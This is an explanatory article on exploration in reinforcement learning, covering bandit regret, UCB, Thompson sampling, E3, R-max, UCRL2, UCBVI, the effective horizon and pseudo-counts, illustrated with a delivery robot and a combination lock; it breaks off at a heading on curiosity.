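# Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Rare Outcomes, Changing Environments and Safety

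## What is exploration, and why does a learning agent need it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing what follows. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, instead of a correct answer, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Engineers have used the method to train game players, robot controllers and language models.

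Exploration means taking actions in order to learn about them, even if this may mean less reward now. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) distinguishes reinforcement learning from other machine learning by where the data comes from. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, while an image classifier learns from images that somebody else collected. If the agent visits only a small part of its environment, it has data about only that part and makes worse decisions.

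### A delivery robot and its routes

Consider a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a hospital across town. The agent is the robot's control program. The streets, the traffic and the robot's battery make up the environment. A state is the situation at one moment, including the junction the robot has reached, its remaining charge and the time. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state, such as turning left. The reward might be 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for everything else. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. It may specify a single action or a probability for each action. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from depot to hospital.

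A turn that looks good at the first junction may lead into a traffic jam at the fifth, so the agent has to judge actions by all the reward that comes after them. The usual measure is the return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of the scale: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts as 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps counts as 0.84. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. If the robot had the true action values of the best policy, it could simply take the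 action with the highest value at every junction. In practice it has only estimates, and the estimates come from its own trips.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's battery charge if a low battery can strand it on a hill.

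A bandit problem is much simpler. It is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards, where the choices do not change the situation. Suppose the robot chooses one of $K$ routes each morning, and the next morning finds everything as it was. In the basic version, it learns how the route it took turned out and nothing about the others. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different payout rates. A bandit is in effect an MDP with a single state. Most of the theory of exploration starts with bandits because they have no other complications.

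### Regret, and how a greedy learner gets stuck

Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best given the evidence so far. It competes with exploration because the robot makes only one trip at a time. Trying an unfamiliar road may make a parcel late, but the robot learns nothing about the alternatives if it takes its usual road.

Regret puts a number on how well an agent handles this trade. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it for $T$ rounds as

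$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward of action $a$, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these averages, and $a_t$ is the action the agent took in round $t$. Regret is therefore the reward lost compared with taking the best action every time. How fast it grows matters most. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per round stays constant, but if it grows more slowly than $T$, that average shrinks towards zero.

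An agent that only exploits is called greedy. Suppose the robot is greedy and has two routes. The canal path gets a parcel there on time with probability 0.8 and the high street with probability 0.6, but the robot doesn't know these probabilities at the start. It drives each route once, then always takes the one with the better average so far.

On the canal trip, a fallen branch blocks the path and the parcel is late. The parcel sent by the high street is on time. The canal's average is now 0 and the high street's is 1, so the third parcel and every later one go by the high street. The high street's average will fall towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success. The canal's average stays at 0, since only another canal trip could change it.

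This start has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When it happens, the robot averages 0.2 extra late parcels per delivery for the rest of its working life, or about 200 per thousand deliveries. This start alone therefore adds 24 to the expected regret after a thousand deliveries and 240 after ten thousand, which is linear growth. The total probability of the same lasting loss is higher than 12 percent, because other unlucky sequences also lead to it.

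If the robot overrates a route, it drives that route again and the new trips correct the mistake, but if it underrates a route, it stays away and collects no data that would correct its estimate.

The same thing happens in larger examples. In a simulation from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), a greedy learner chose among three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Over 10,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, it did not always end up choosing the best action. Two early successes with the worst action could be enough to keep it there, because its estimate for that action settled at 0.7 while its estimates for the untried actions stayed at their starting value of 0.5.

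*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy learner can get permanently trapped on a "decoy" action even when the actions are related, so that a trip down one street gives information about another. This happens when the first samples of the other actions fit a false model of the rewards in which the decoy is best, and the decoy's rewards then stay close to their true average. The false model predicts that same average, so further samples of the decoy give the learner no reason to switch.

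### Four basic rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the agent takes the action with the best estimate, and with probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two routes, the stuck robot takes the canal path on about 5 percent of its trips, and the canal's average soon rises above the high street's. But the random trips never stop. Once the robot prefers the canal, it still sends 5 percent of parcels down the high street, which adds about ten late parcels per thousand. A common remedy is to shrink $\epsilon$ over time. Another drawback is that epsilon-greedy spends as many random trials on an action that is almost certainly bad as on one the agent hardly knows.

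Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the choice depend on how far apart the estimates are. The agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\hat\mu(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(\hat\mu(b)/\tau)}$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is a "temperature": close to zero the rule is nearly greedy, and at high values it is nearly random. Murphy compares it with epsilon-greedy on two actions, with $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, softmax splits its choices 45 to 55, and when they are 1 and 9 it practically always takes the better one. Epsilon-greedy splits them 5 to 95 in both cases. But softmax looks only at the estimates and ignores how many trials stand behind them. With $\tau = 0.2$ the stuck robot, with estimates of 0 and about 0.6, retries the canal roughly once in 21 trips. After it has learned the true rates,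 the same temperature sends 27 percent of its parcels the worse way.

The upper confidence bound rule, UCB for short, does take account of the number of trials. It rests on optimism, which means treating poorly known actions as if they were as good as the data still allow. In the version that Slivkins presents, the agent tries each action once and then always takes the one with the highest score,

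$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken it. The second term is the confidence radius, a margin that the true average is very unlikely to exceed. It shrinks as trials accumulate. An action can thus earn a high score by paying well or by being unfamiliar. For a robot with a thousand deliveries ahead of it, the canal's score after one failure is 0 + 3.72. The high street's is 4.72 after its first success, so the third parcel goes that way. Its score then drops to 3.63 at most, and the fourth parcel goes by the canal whatever happened to the third.

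Thompson sampling gets a similar effect from chance. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the success rate of each action. In every round it draws one plausible rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. For success-or-failure rewards, a beta distribution is convenient and needs two counts per action. Both start at 1; a success adds one to the first count and a failure adds one to the second. After its bad start, the robot has counts of (1, 2) for the canal and (2, 1) for the high street, so the canal has a one in six chance of getting the next parcel. Suppose the robot doesn't choose the canal again until it is quite sure that the high street's rate is 0.6. The canal's chance of being chosen on each trip is still 0.16, so the robot will soon try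 it again.

Thompson sampling is selective about what it explores. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 trials of one action, 400 in 1,000 of a second, and 2 in 5 of a third. The second and third actions look about equally good on average, but only the third has had so few trials that it might still turn out to be the best. Thompson sampling therefore picks the third with probability 0.18 and the second practically never.

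Epsilon-greedy with a fixed $\epsilon$ still has linear regret. Slivkins shows that regret grows as about $T^{2/3}$ if $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, and as about $\sqrt{KT}$ with UCB, up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can do much better than UCB in the worst case. Telling apart two actions whose averages differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials, and every algorithm has expected regret at least proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$ on some set of averages. On a fixed problem with clear gaps between the averages, UCB's regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$.

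These statements are about long runs, and a robot may make only a few hundred deliveries. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that, over a fixed number of rounds, accepting a small risk of getting stuck can lose less reward than the exploration needed to rule it out. Their rule stays greedy but scores each action as $(S+\alpha)/(N+\beta)$, where $S$ is its successes, $N$ its trials, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are imaginary successes and trials added at the start. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the canal path scores 0.67 after its one failure. The high street's score drifts down towards 0.6, and once it falls below 0.67, the robot tries the canal path again.

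In the paper's simulations, calibrated versions of this rule matched or beat Thompson sampling. For any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, regret still eventually grows linearly, but the slope falls exponentially as the imaginary evidence grows. The greedy trap is therefore a real defect, but how much it hurts performance depends on how long the agent runs. The result applies to success-or-failure rewards whose success rates never change.

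### Where the basic rules fall short

The canal example is easy partly because either route succeeds more often than not, so the robot can learn from a handful of trips. Many real tasks have a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere, so an agent learns nothing about success from most attempts. Suppose the fastest way to the hospital is a service tunnel that the robot can reach only by making twelve particular turns in a row. A robot that turns at random will almost never get there, and until it does, nothing in its estimates indicates that the tunnel exists. Trying every route is also impractical, because the number of paths through a street network generally grows exponentially with the number of street segments.

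The success rates in the example are also fixed, whereas in a real town they change as roads are repaved or dug up. A robot that has rightly settled on the canal path will notice if that path gets worse, because it is there every day, but not if the high street gets better. Amin and colleagues credit Richard Sutton with an early demonstration, in 1990, that an agent in mazes that changed over time needed to keep choosing actions that looked inferior, even though this could reduce its reward in the short run. Regret as defined above is also no longer the right measure when conditions change, because no single route is best throughout. Theorists instead use dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment.

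Finally, the worst that can happen in the example is a late parcel. The bandit model assumes that every morning starts afresh, so a mistake adds at most one parcel to the total regret and leaves the agent free to choose better in the next round. But a robot that falls into the canal can make no more deliveries. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, especially on physical robots. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to learn by trial without unacceptable or irreversible harm. More sophisticated exploration methods do not remove the danger by themselves. UCB, for example, gives its largest bonus to the action with the fewest trials, which could be a dangerous one, such as taking the short cut across the ice in January.

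## Why does random exploration miss rare outcomes, and which methods find them?

An outcome may be rare because the agent needs a long, exact sequence of actions to reach it, because it depends on a chance event in the environment, or because the opportunity for it seldom arises. Better exploration helps a great deal with long sequences, somewhat with rare opportunities and hardly at all with chance events.

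The robot's visits to the service tunnel are rare only because it doesn't know the exact sequence of twelve turns that leads there. A better search can find that sequence sooner, and once the robot knows it, it can reach the tunnel on every trip.

If a water main bursts by chance and floods the high street on one day in a thousand, the robot will wait about a thousand days to see it, whichever way it drives. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives a minimal example with two states and a single action. With probability $1-\Delta$, the action leaves the agent in a state with no reward, and with probability $\Delta$, it moves the agent permanently to a state with high reward. Every agent needs about $1/\Delta$ steps to reach the second state. Engineers can make such events more frequent in a simulator, but a robot on the street cannot.

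Now suppose a private bridge opens to traffic on a few public holidays each year. A single turn on one of those days would reveal a shortcut, but the robot has to be exploring that day. The robot can't control when the bridge opens, but it can make use of the days when it does.

### A lock with twenty positions

The standard example of a hard sequence is a combination lock, which Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls a key lock. A lock might have 20 positions and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Pressing the correct button at the twentieth position gives a reward of 1, and no other press gives a reward. An attempt begins at the start and ends with a wrong press or the reward.

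An agent that presses buttons at random gets all twenty right with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about once in 1.05 million attempts. Most attempts end early, so success takes about 2.1 million presses on average. Each extra position doubles the expected number of attempts, so a lock with 30 positions takes more than a billion on average.

Epsilon-greedy can do far worse than that. Suppose the wrong button gives a hundredth of a point every time. The agent then estimates a higher value for the wrong button at every position, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it presses the correct one with probability 0.05. The chance of opening the lock in one attempt is $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. At a billion attempts per second, the agent would need about three billion years.

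Counting trials does not solve the problem by itself. In the lock without the small rewards, an agent that applies the UCB rule separately at each position has no rewards to tell the buttons apart, so it always presses the one it has tried less often there. Half of its attempts get past the first position, a quarter get past the second, and so on. Opening the lock still takes about half a million attempts on average, because the rule compares only the buttons at the current position and does not direct the agent toward the unexplored part of the lock.

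An agent that plans ahead can do this. It records where each button led and assumes any untested button leads to the highest possible reward. Before each attempt, it works out a route to an untested button. Both buttons are untested at the start, so it presses one. If that button is wrong, the agent is back at the start and presses the other, which takes it to the second position. There it has two more untested buttons. If it presses the wrong one, it returns to the second position by the press it already knows and tries the other.

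The lock has 20 × 2 = 40 pairs of a position and a button. Every attempt tests at least one new pair, and because the lock is deterministic, one test is enough to learn what a pair does. The agent therefore needs at most 40 attempts. Only one button at each position is wrong, which lowers the limit to 21 attempts and at most 230 presses in total.

According to Langford, epsilon-greedy may need on the order of $A^S$ exploratory steps to find a good policy in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Delayed Q-learning needs about $SA$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required precision, and no algorithm can improve on $SA$ in the worst case. For the lock, $A^S$ is about a million and $SA$ is 40.

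### Exploration that fades too fast

Shrinking $\epsilon$ over time reduces regret in a bandit problem, but it can make an agent miss rare opportunities. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with $\epsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$ may fail to learn about things that become visible at exponentially growing intervals.

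Suppose the bridge opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over the agent's whole life the number of exploratory steps grows without limit, although slowly: it averages about 14 in the first million steps. But the expected number that fall on a day when the bridge is open is

$$\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1$$

and the probability that none of them does is

$$\left(1-\frac12\right)\left(1-\frac14\right)\left(1-\frac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

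So the agent has about a 29 percent chance of never exploring while the bridge is open, even if it runs forever. If an exploratory step picks at random between the bridge and the usual road, half of these steps take the usual road, and the chance of never trying the bridge rises to 58 percent. Nearly all of the agent's chance to try the bridge comes at the early openings, because the expected number of exploratory steps at all openings after the tenth is about 0.001 in total.

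A slower schedule such as $1/\sqrt{t}$ raises the expected number of well-timed trials only to 2.4. Cohen and his co-authors add that for any slower decay, there may be even rarer events. A constant $\epsilon$ would eventually find the bridge, but its regret would grow linearly.

Exploration works better when its rate depends on how often the agent has met the situation. If the robot explores with probability $1/n$ the $n$th time the bridge is open, the expected number of trials is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit. To count the openings, the robot must recognise an open bridge as a distinct state, so its record of the situation has to include the bridge.

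### E3 and R-max: find a good plan or find something new

The lock is deterministic, so the agent learns everything about a button by trying it once. In most MDPs an action can lead to several states, and the agent has to try it many times to estimate the probabilities. For a long time theorists could only prove that agents would succeed in the limit. Q-learning, a method that updates action values directly from experience, reaches the correct values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this guarantee doesn't specify how the agent should make those visits or how long learning will take.

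Kearns and Singh gave one of the first answers for general MDPs, an algorithm called E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"). The number of actions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the other quantities that describe the problem.

E3 begins with balanced wandering. In a state it has visited before, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, and it records the rewards and the next states. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough for these records to be accurate, it counts the state as known. Because the number of states is limited, repeated visits must make some state known fairly soon.

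The agent then builds a model of the known states and combines all other states into one extra state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave in the model. Whenever it is in a known state, it computes two plans for the next $H$ steps. The first maximizes reward in the model. The second maximizes the chance of reaching the extra state, and so of leaving the known states. If the first plan's return is close to the best possible, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it follows the second.

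At least one of the plans must be good. In the real environment, the best policy's possible paths either stay among known states or leave them. If the paths that stay contribute at least $\alpha$ less than the best possible return, the paths that leave must contribute at least $\alpha$. No path's return can exceed $G_{\max}$, so the probability of leaving must be at least $\alpha/G_{\max}$. The agent can find a plan that leaves with at least that probability, because all the steps up to the exit lie in states it knows. Kearns and Singh call this the "Explore or Exploit Lemma". Each exit adds a visit to a poorly known state, and every state becomes known after a limited number of these visits. The agent may stop exploring before then if the known part of the environment is good enough.

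*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removes the choice between two plans. Its agent always has a complete but initially inaccurate model of the environment, which assumes that every action in every state gives the maximum reward. The agent follows the best plan in this model and corrects the model from what it observes. It collects roughly the reward it expected if the plan stays in well-tested states, and if the plan reaches untested ones, it learns whether they are as good as the model assumed. The planner for the combination lock above works this way. R-MAX also achieves near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, and its guarantee extends to some games against an opponent.

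### Regret bounds for optimistic planning

The guarantees for E3 and R-max limit how long an agent takes to perform well. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) bound the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses while it learns. They calculate that the earlier guarantees translate into regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps at best, while the regret of their algorithm, UCRL2, grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

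UCRL2 extends the confidence radius of the bandit rule to a whole MDP. For each state and action, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities, and calculates how far the true values could plausibly be from these estimates. Of the MDPs that fit within these margins, the agent picks the one that allows the most reward and follows the best policy for it. It keeps this policy until it has doubled its number of trials of some state-action pair, then computes a new one. The policy is good if the chosen MDP is accurate, and otherwise it soon produces data that rule that MDP out.

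With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the MDP. To find the diameter, take any two states and the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter is the longest such average travel time between any pair. It enters the bound because an exploratory action can land the agent in a bad part of the environment, and the way back may take up to $D$ steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP of that size, so UCRL2 has the right dependence on time but may be improvable in $D$ and $S$.

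Such bounds describe how the difficulty grows but are of little use as forecasts. The 20-position lock has 20 states, two actions and a diameter of 19. The corresponding formula guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, that UCRL2 comes within a fifth of the best possible reward rate after about $2 \times 10^{14}$ steps. An agent that presses buttons at random first opens the lock after 2.1 million presses on average. With 60 positions, the guarantee grows to about $2 \times 10^{17}$ steps, but random play needs more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ presses on average, and each added position doubles that average. An optimistic learner will usually be much faster than its guarantee, judging by the 230 presses on the deterministic lock.

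Many tasks come in episodes: after a fixed number of steps, $H$, the agent starts again. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed UCBVI, or upper confidence bound value iteration, for this case. Value iteration is the usual way to solve a known MDP. It begins at the last step of an episode, where the best action is easy to find, and works backwards, so that the value of each action includes the value of the states it leads to. UCBVI does the same with estimated probabilities and adds an exploration bonus to every action:

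$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\, V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a)$$

Here $h$ is the step within the episode, $\hat P$ is the estimated transition probability and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest $Q_{h+1}$ in state $s'$. UCBVI caps each value at its previous value and at the highest possible return. In every episode, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_h$.

Working backwards carries a bonus to the earlier states from which the agent can reach it. An untested button at position 15 of the lock raises the value of position 15, which raises the value of the correct button at position 14, and so on back to the start. Unlike the position-by-position UCB rule, this gives the agent a reason to make fourteen familiar presses in a row to reach an untested one.

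Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, give the simplest form of the bonus as

$$b(s,a) = \frac{2HL}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The original paper had a 7 in place of the 2. With this bonus, regret grows as $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Azar and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt{HSAT}$ with a second bonus that takes into account how much the value of the next state varies. If an action nearly always leads to equally good states, the agent needs fewer trials to estimate its value, and the bonus can be smaller. No algorithm can beat $\sqrt{HSAT}$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But UCBVI attains it only when $T$ is at least about $H^3S^3A$, which for a task the size of the lock is 128 million steps.

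The simple bonus is very cautious in practice. With 20 steps per episode, 20 states, two actions, a million steps in total and $\delta = 0.1$, the bonus is about $976/\sqrt{N}$. It stays above 20, the most the agent could earn in an episode, until the agent has tried the action about 2,400 times.

Drago and colleagues ran the algorithms on random MDPs with only three states and three actions. With the simple bonus, regret began to flatten only in the runs of a million episodes, while the variance-based version did far better throughout. They also used RiverSwim, a standard exploration test in which a swimmer has to swim upstream to reach the larger reward. There, tighter constants alone roughly halved the variance-based version's regret. MVP, an algorithm from 2024, has the best guarantee of all, which holds for any number of steps, but its regret on RiverSwim did not flatten in the time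 allowed. On problems this small, the constants that theorists usually ignore matter more than the growth rate. Theorists are also still studying the role of episode length, for example in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026).

### Posterior sampling

Thompson sampling also works in MDPs, where it is called posterior sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over MDPs, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. At the start of each episode, it draws one MDP, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it has seen.

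The agent should keep the same draw for the whole episode. Suppose it has learned the first ten positions of the lock but doesn't yet know which button at position 11 is correct. In any MDP it draws, one of them leads onwards, so the agent goes to position 11 and tries that button. If it drew a new MDP before each press, its guesses about distant rewards could change from one position to the next, and it might never finish a long plan.

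With posterior sampling, the agent doesn't have to search all plausible MDPs for the most favourable one, but the method's guarantees were weaker at first. When Azar and colleagues wrote their paper in 2017, plain posterior sampling had bounds only on Bayesian regret, the average over problems drawn from the agent's own starting distribution. Such a bound allows heavy losses on a problem that this distribution treats as unlikely. Azar and colleagues mention a variant that had just obtained a bound for every individual problem by combining several draws optimistically.

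Posterior sampling can work without assuming that the environment is an MDP. Cohen and his co-authors describe a version that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and follows the best policy for each sampled environment for longer and longer periods. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps sampling it and gathers unlimited experience of what the best policy would do there. The agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero over time. However, the guarantee sets no time limit, and it compares the agent only with the best it could achieve from wherever it has ended up.

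### What the guarantees depend on

Apart from that last result, all these methods need a state space small enough for the agent to return to the same states repeatedly, and they need the agent to observe which state it is in. Kearns and Singh list both as caveats to their theorem. The number of states grows quickly. The delivery robot has 4.8 million, from 500 junctions, 100 levels of battery charge and 96 quarter-hours in a day. With three possible turns in each state, there are 14.4 million state-action pairs, and at one turn per minute the robot would need 27 years to try each of them once. In large environments, designers therefore replace the count $N(s,a)$ with an estimate of how unfamiliar a situation is.

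The methods also depend on the agent being able to undo its mistakes. In UCBVI, the agent restarts after every $H$ steps, so a bad episode adds at most $H$ to its regret. UCRL2 has no restarts, and its regret bound grows with the diameter $D$. If the robot can fall into the canal and no policy gets it out, $D$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret.

E3 has no restarts either. In its main setting, where the goal is a high long-run average reward, Kearns and Singh assume that each policy's average is the same wherever the agent begins, so early losses don't affect it in the long run. To allow for environments in which this assumption fails, they have to lower the standard for the best achievable result. When later rewards count for less, early losses always affect the total, and they guarantee only a policy that is nearly optimal from the state in which the agent stops. They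 write that such an agent cannot recover from its "youthful mistakes". A robot at the bottom of the canal can meet this guarantee if its policy is nearly optimal from there. Cohen and his co-authors prove that sufficiently thorough exploration is dangerous when destruction is possible.

### Why random exploration often works anyway

Some of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms rely on random exploration despite its weaknesses. Two of them, DQN and PPO, are deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to represent a policy or its action values. DQN learns action values and usually explores with epsilon-greedy, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of a randomised policy. Neither plans a route to unfamiliar states, but both have learned to play many video games.

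Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain this with a measure of how far ahead an agent has to search. They start from GORP ("greedy over random policy"), a simple algorithm for deterministic environments. From the starting state, GORP tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions. It runs each sequence $m$ times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and repeats the process from the next step.

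An episode of $H$ steps has $H$ actions to fix. For each of them GORP tries $A^k$ sequences, with $m$ rollouts of $H$ steps apiece, so the total number of steps is

$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of rollouts GORP needs, when it looks $k$ steps ahead, to have at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, any algorithm needs about $H A^H/2$ steps, because it may have to go through half of all possible action sequences. If $H_{\text{eff}}$ is much smaller than $H$, the task is far easier than that.

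If the lock rewards only one sequence of twenty presses, a random rollout after a correct first press succeeds about once in half a million tries. GORP therefore needs an enormous number of rollouts to detect that this press was better than the other, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If the lock instead gives one point for every correct press before the first mistake, random play averages nearly two points after a correct first press and zero after a wrong one, so a few rollouts are enough. This remains true if the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. Delaying the reward is harmless as long as random play still collects different amounts after good and bad actions.

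To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles. They shortened the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that they could map every state of each environment, up to tens of millions. In 104 of the environments, an agent would act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under random play. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

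The effective horizon also predicted how long learning would take. Across the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula and 0.26 for a bound based on optimistic exploration. The optimistic bound was slightly closer to the actual step counts, but it was a poor guide to which environments were harder. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, compared with a worst case of about $10^{25}$.

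The evidence for the effective horizon is weaker when designers add intermediate rewards. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change in learning time for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon is also hard to calculate without a complete map of the environment, which nobody has for a new task, and it doesn't account for a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

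GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, so it works poorly when the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced its averages with a neural network that predicts the return of random play from any state. They tested the new algorithm, SQIRL, on the same 155 environments, altered to have a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action at each step. PPO solved 96 of them, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. On six full-length Atari games, it beat both in three and lost to both in two. The researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment and offer it as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning rather than as a competitor. Still, SQIRL explores only by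 random play, so its results suggest that PPO and DQN succeed largely in tasks where random play already reveals which actions are good.

Random exploration works when good and bad choices lead to visibly different returns even if the agent acts randomly afterwards, and many benchmark games have this property. It fails when the returns look the same until the agent has completed a long, exact sequence of actions. In the original test, PPO and DQN both failed to find the best policy in 36 of the 155 environments.

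The version of the measure for random environments also increases when a decision depends on rare chance events. It adds $\log_A(1/\Delta^2)$ to the number of steps the agent must look ahead, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best, on a scale where the highest total reward is 1. Suppose two roads are equally good except that one carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the whole reward. Then $\Delta$ is 0.0001, and with two actions this adds nearly 27 steps to the effective horizon, more than the length of the 20-position lock, even though choosing a road takes a single turn.

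## How do agents search when there are too many states to count?

The planners that open the combination lock quickly count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Those counts are useless if no state comes up twice. Suppose the delivery robot has a camera and treats each image as a state. The light, the pedestrians and the parked cars never look exactly the same again, so almost every image has a count of zero. A street the robot has driven a hundred times gets the same bonus as one it has never entered.

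Most research on this problem has used games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) puts the number of states at up to $2^{1024}$, because the console has 1,024 bits of memory. Two games became the standard tests. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. In Pitfall, the player searches a jungle of 255 rooms for treasure, and random actions are more likely to lose points than to win them.

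The usual solution is to replace the count with another measure of unfamiliarity and train the agent on

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t$$

where $r^e_t$ is the reward from the task, $r^i_t$ is the exploration bonus and $\beta$ sets its weight. Researchers still judge the agent by the task reward alone.

### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) derives a kind of count from a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images the agent has seen so far. Seeing an image once more raises its probability a lot if the image is unfamiliar, but hardly at all if it is familiar.

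Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ before the model learns from it and $\rho'(x)$ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count $\hat N(x)$ and a pseudo-total $\hat n$ are the numbers that satisfy

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\hat N(x)}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'(x) = \frac{\hat N(x)+1}{\hat n+1}$$

so that one more sighting adds exactly one to the count. The solution is

$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(x)\bigr)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

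If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the image about twice. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The full bonus is $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N(x)+0.01}$. It is 0.036 in the first case, 0.0036 in the second and 0.5 for a completely new image. Two pictures of the same street have much in common, so seeing one also raises the pseudo-count of the other.

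Bellemare and his co-authors checked this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true number, but it ranked common and rare events correctly. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

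### Curiosity and the noisy TV

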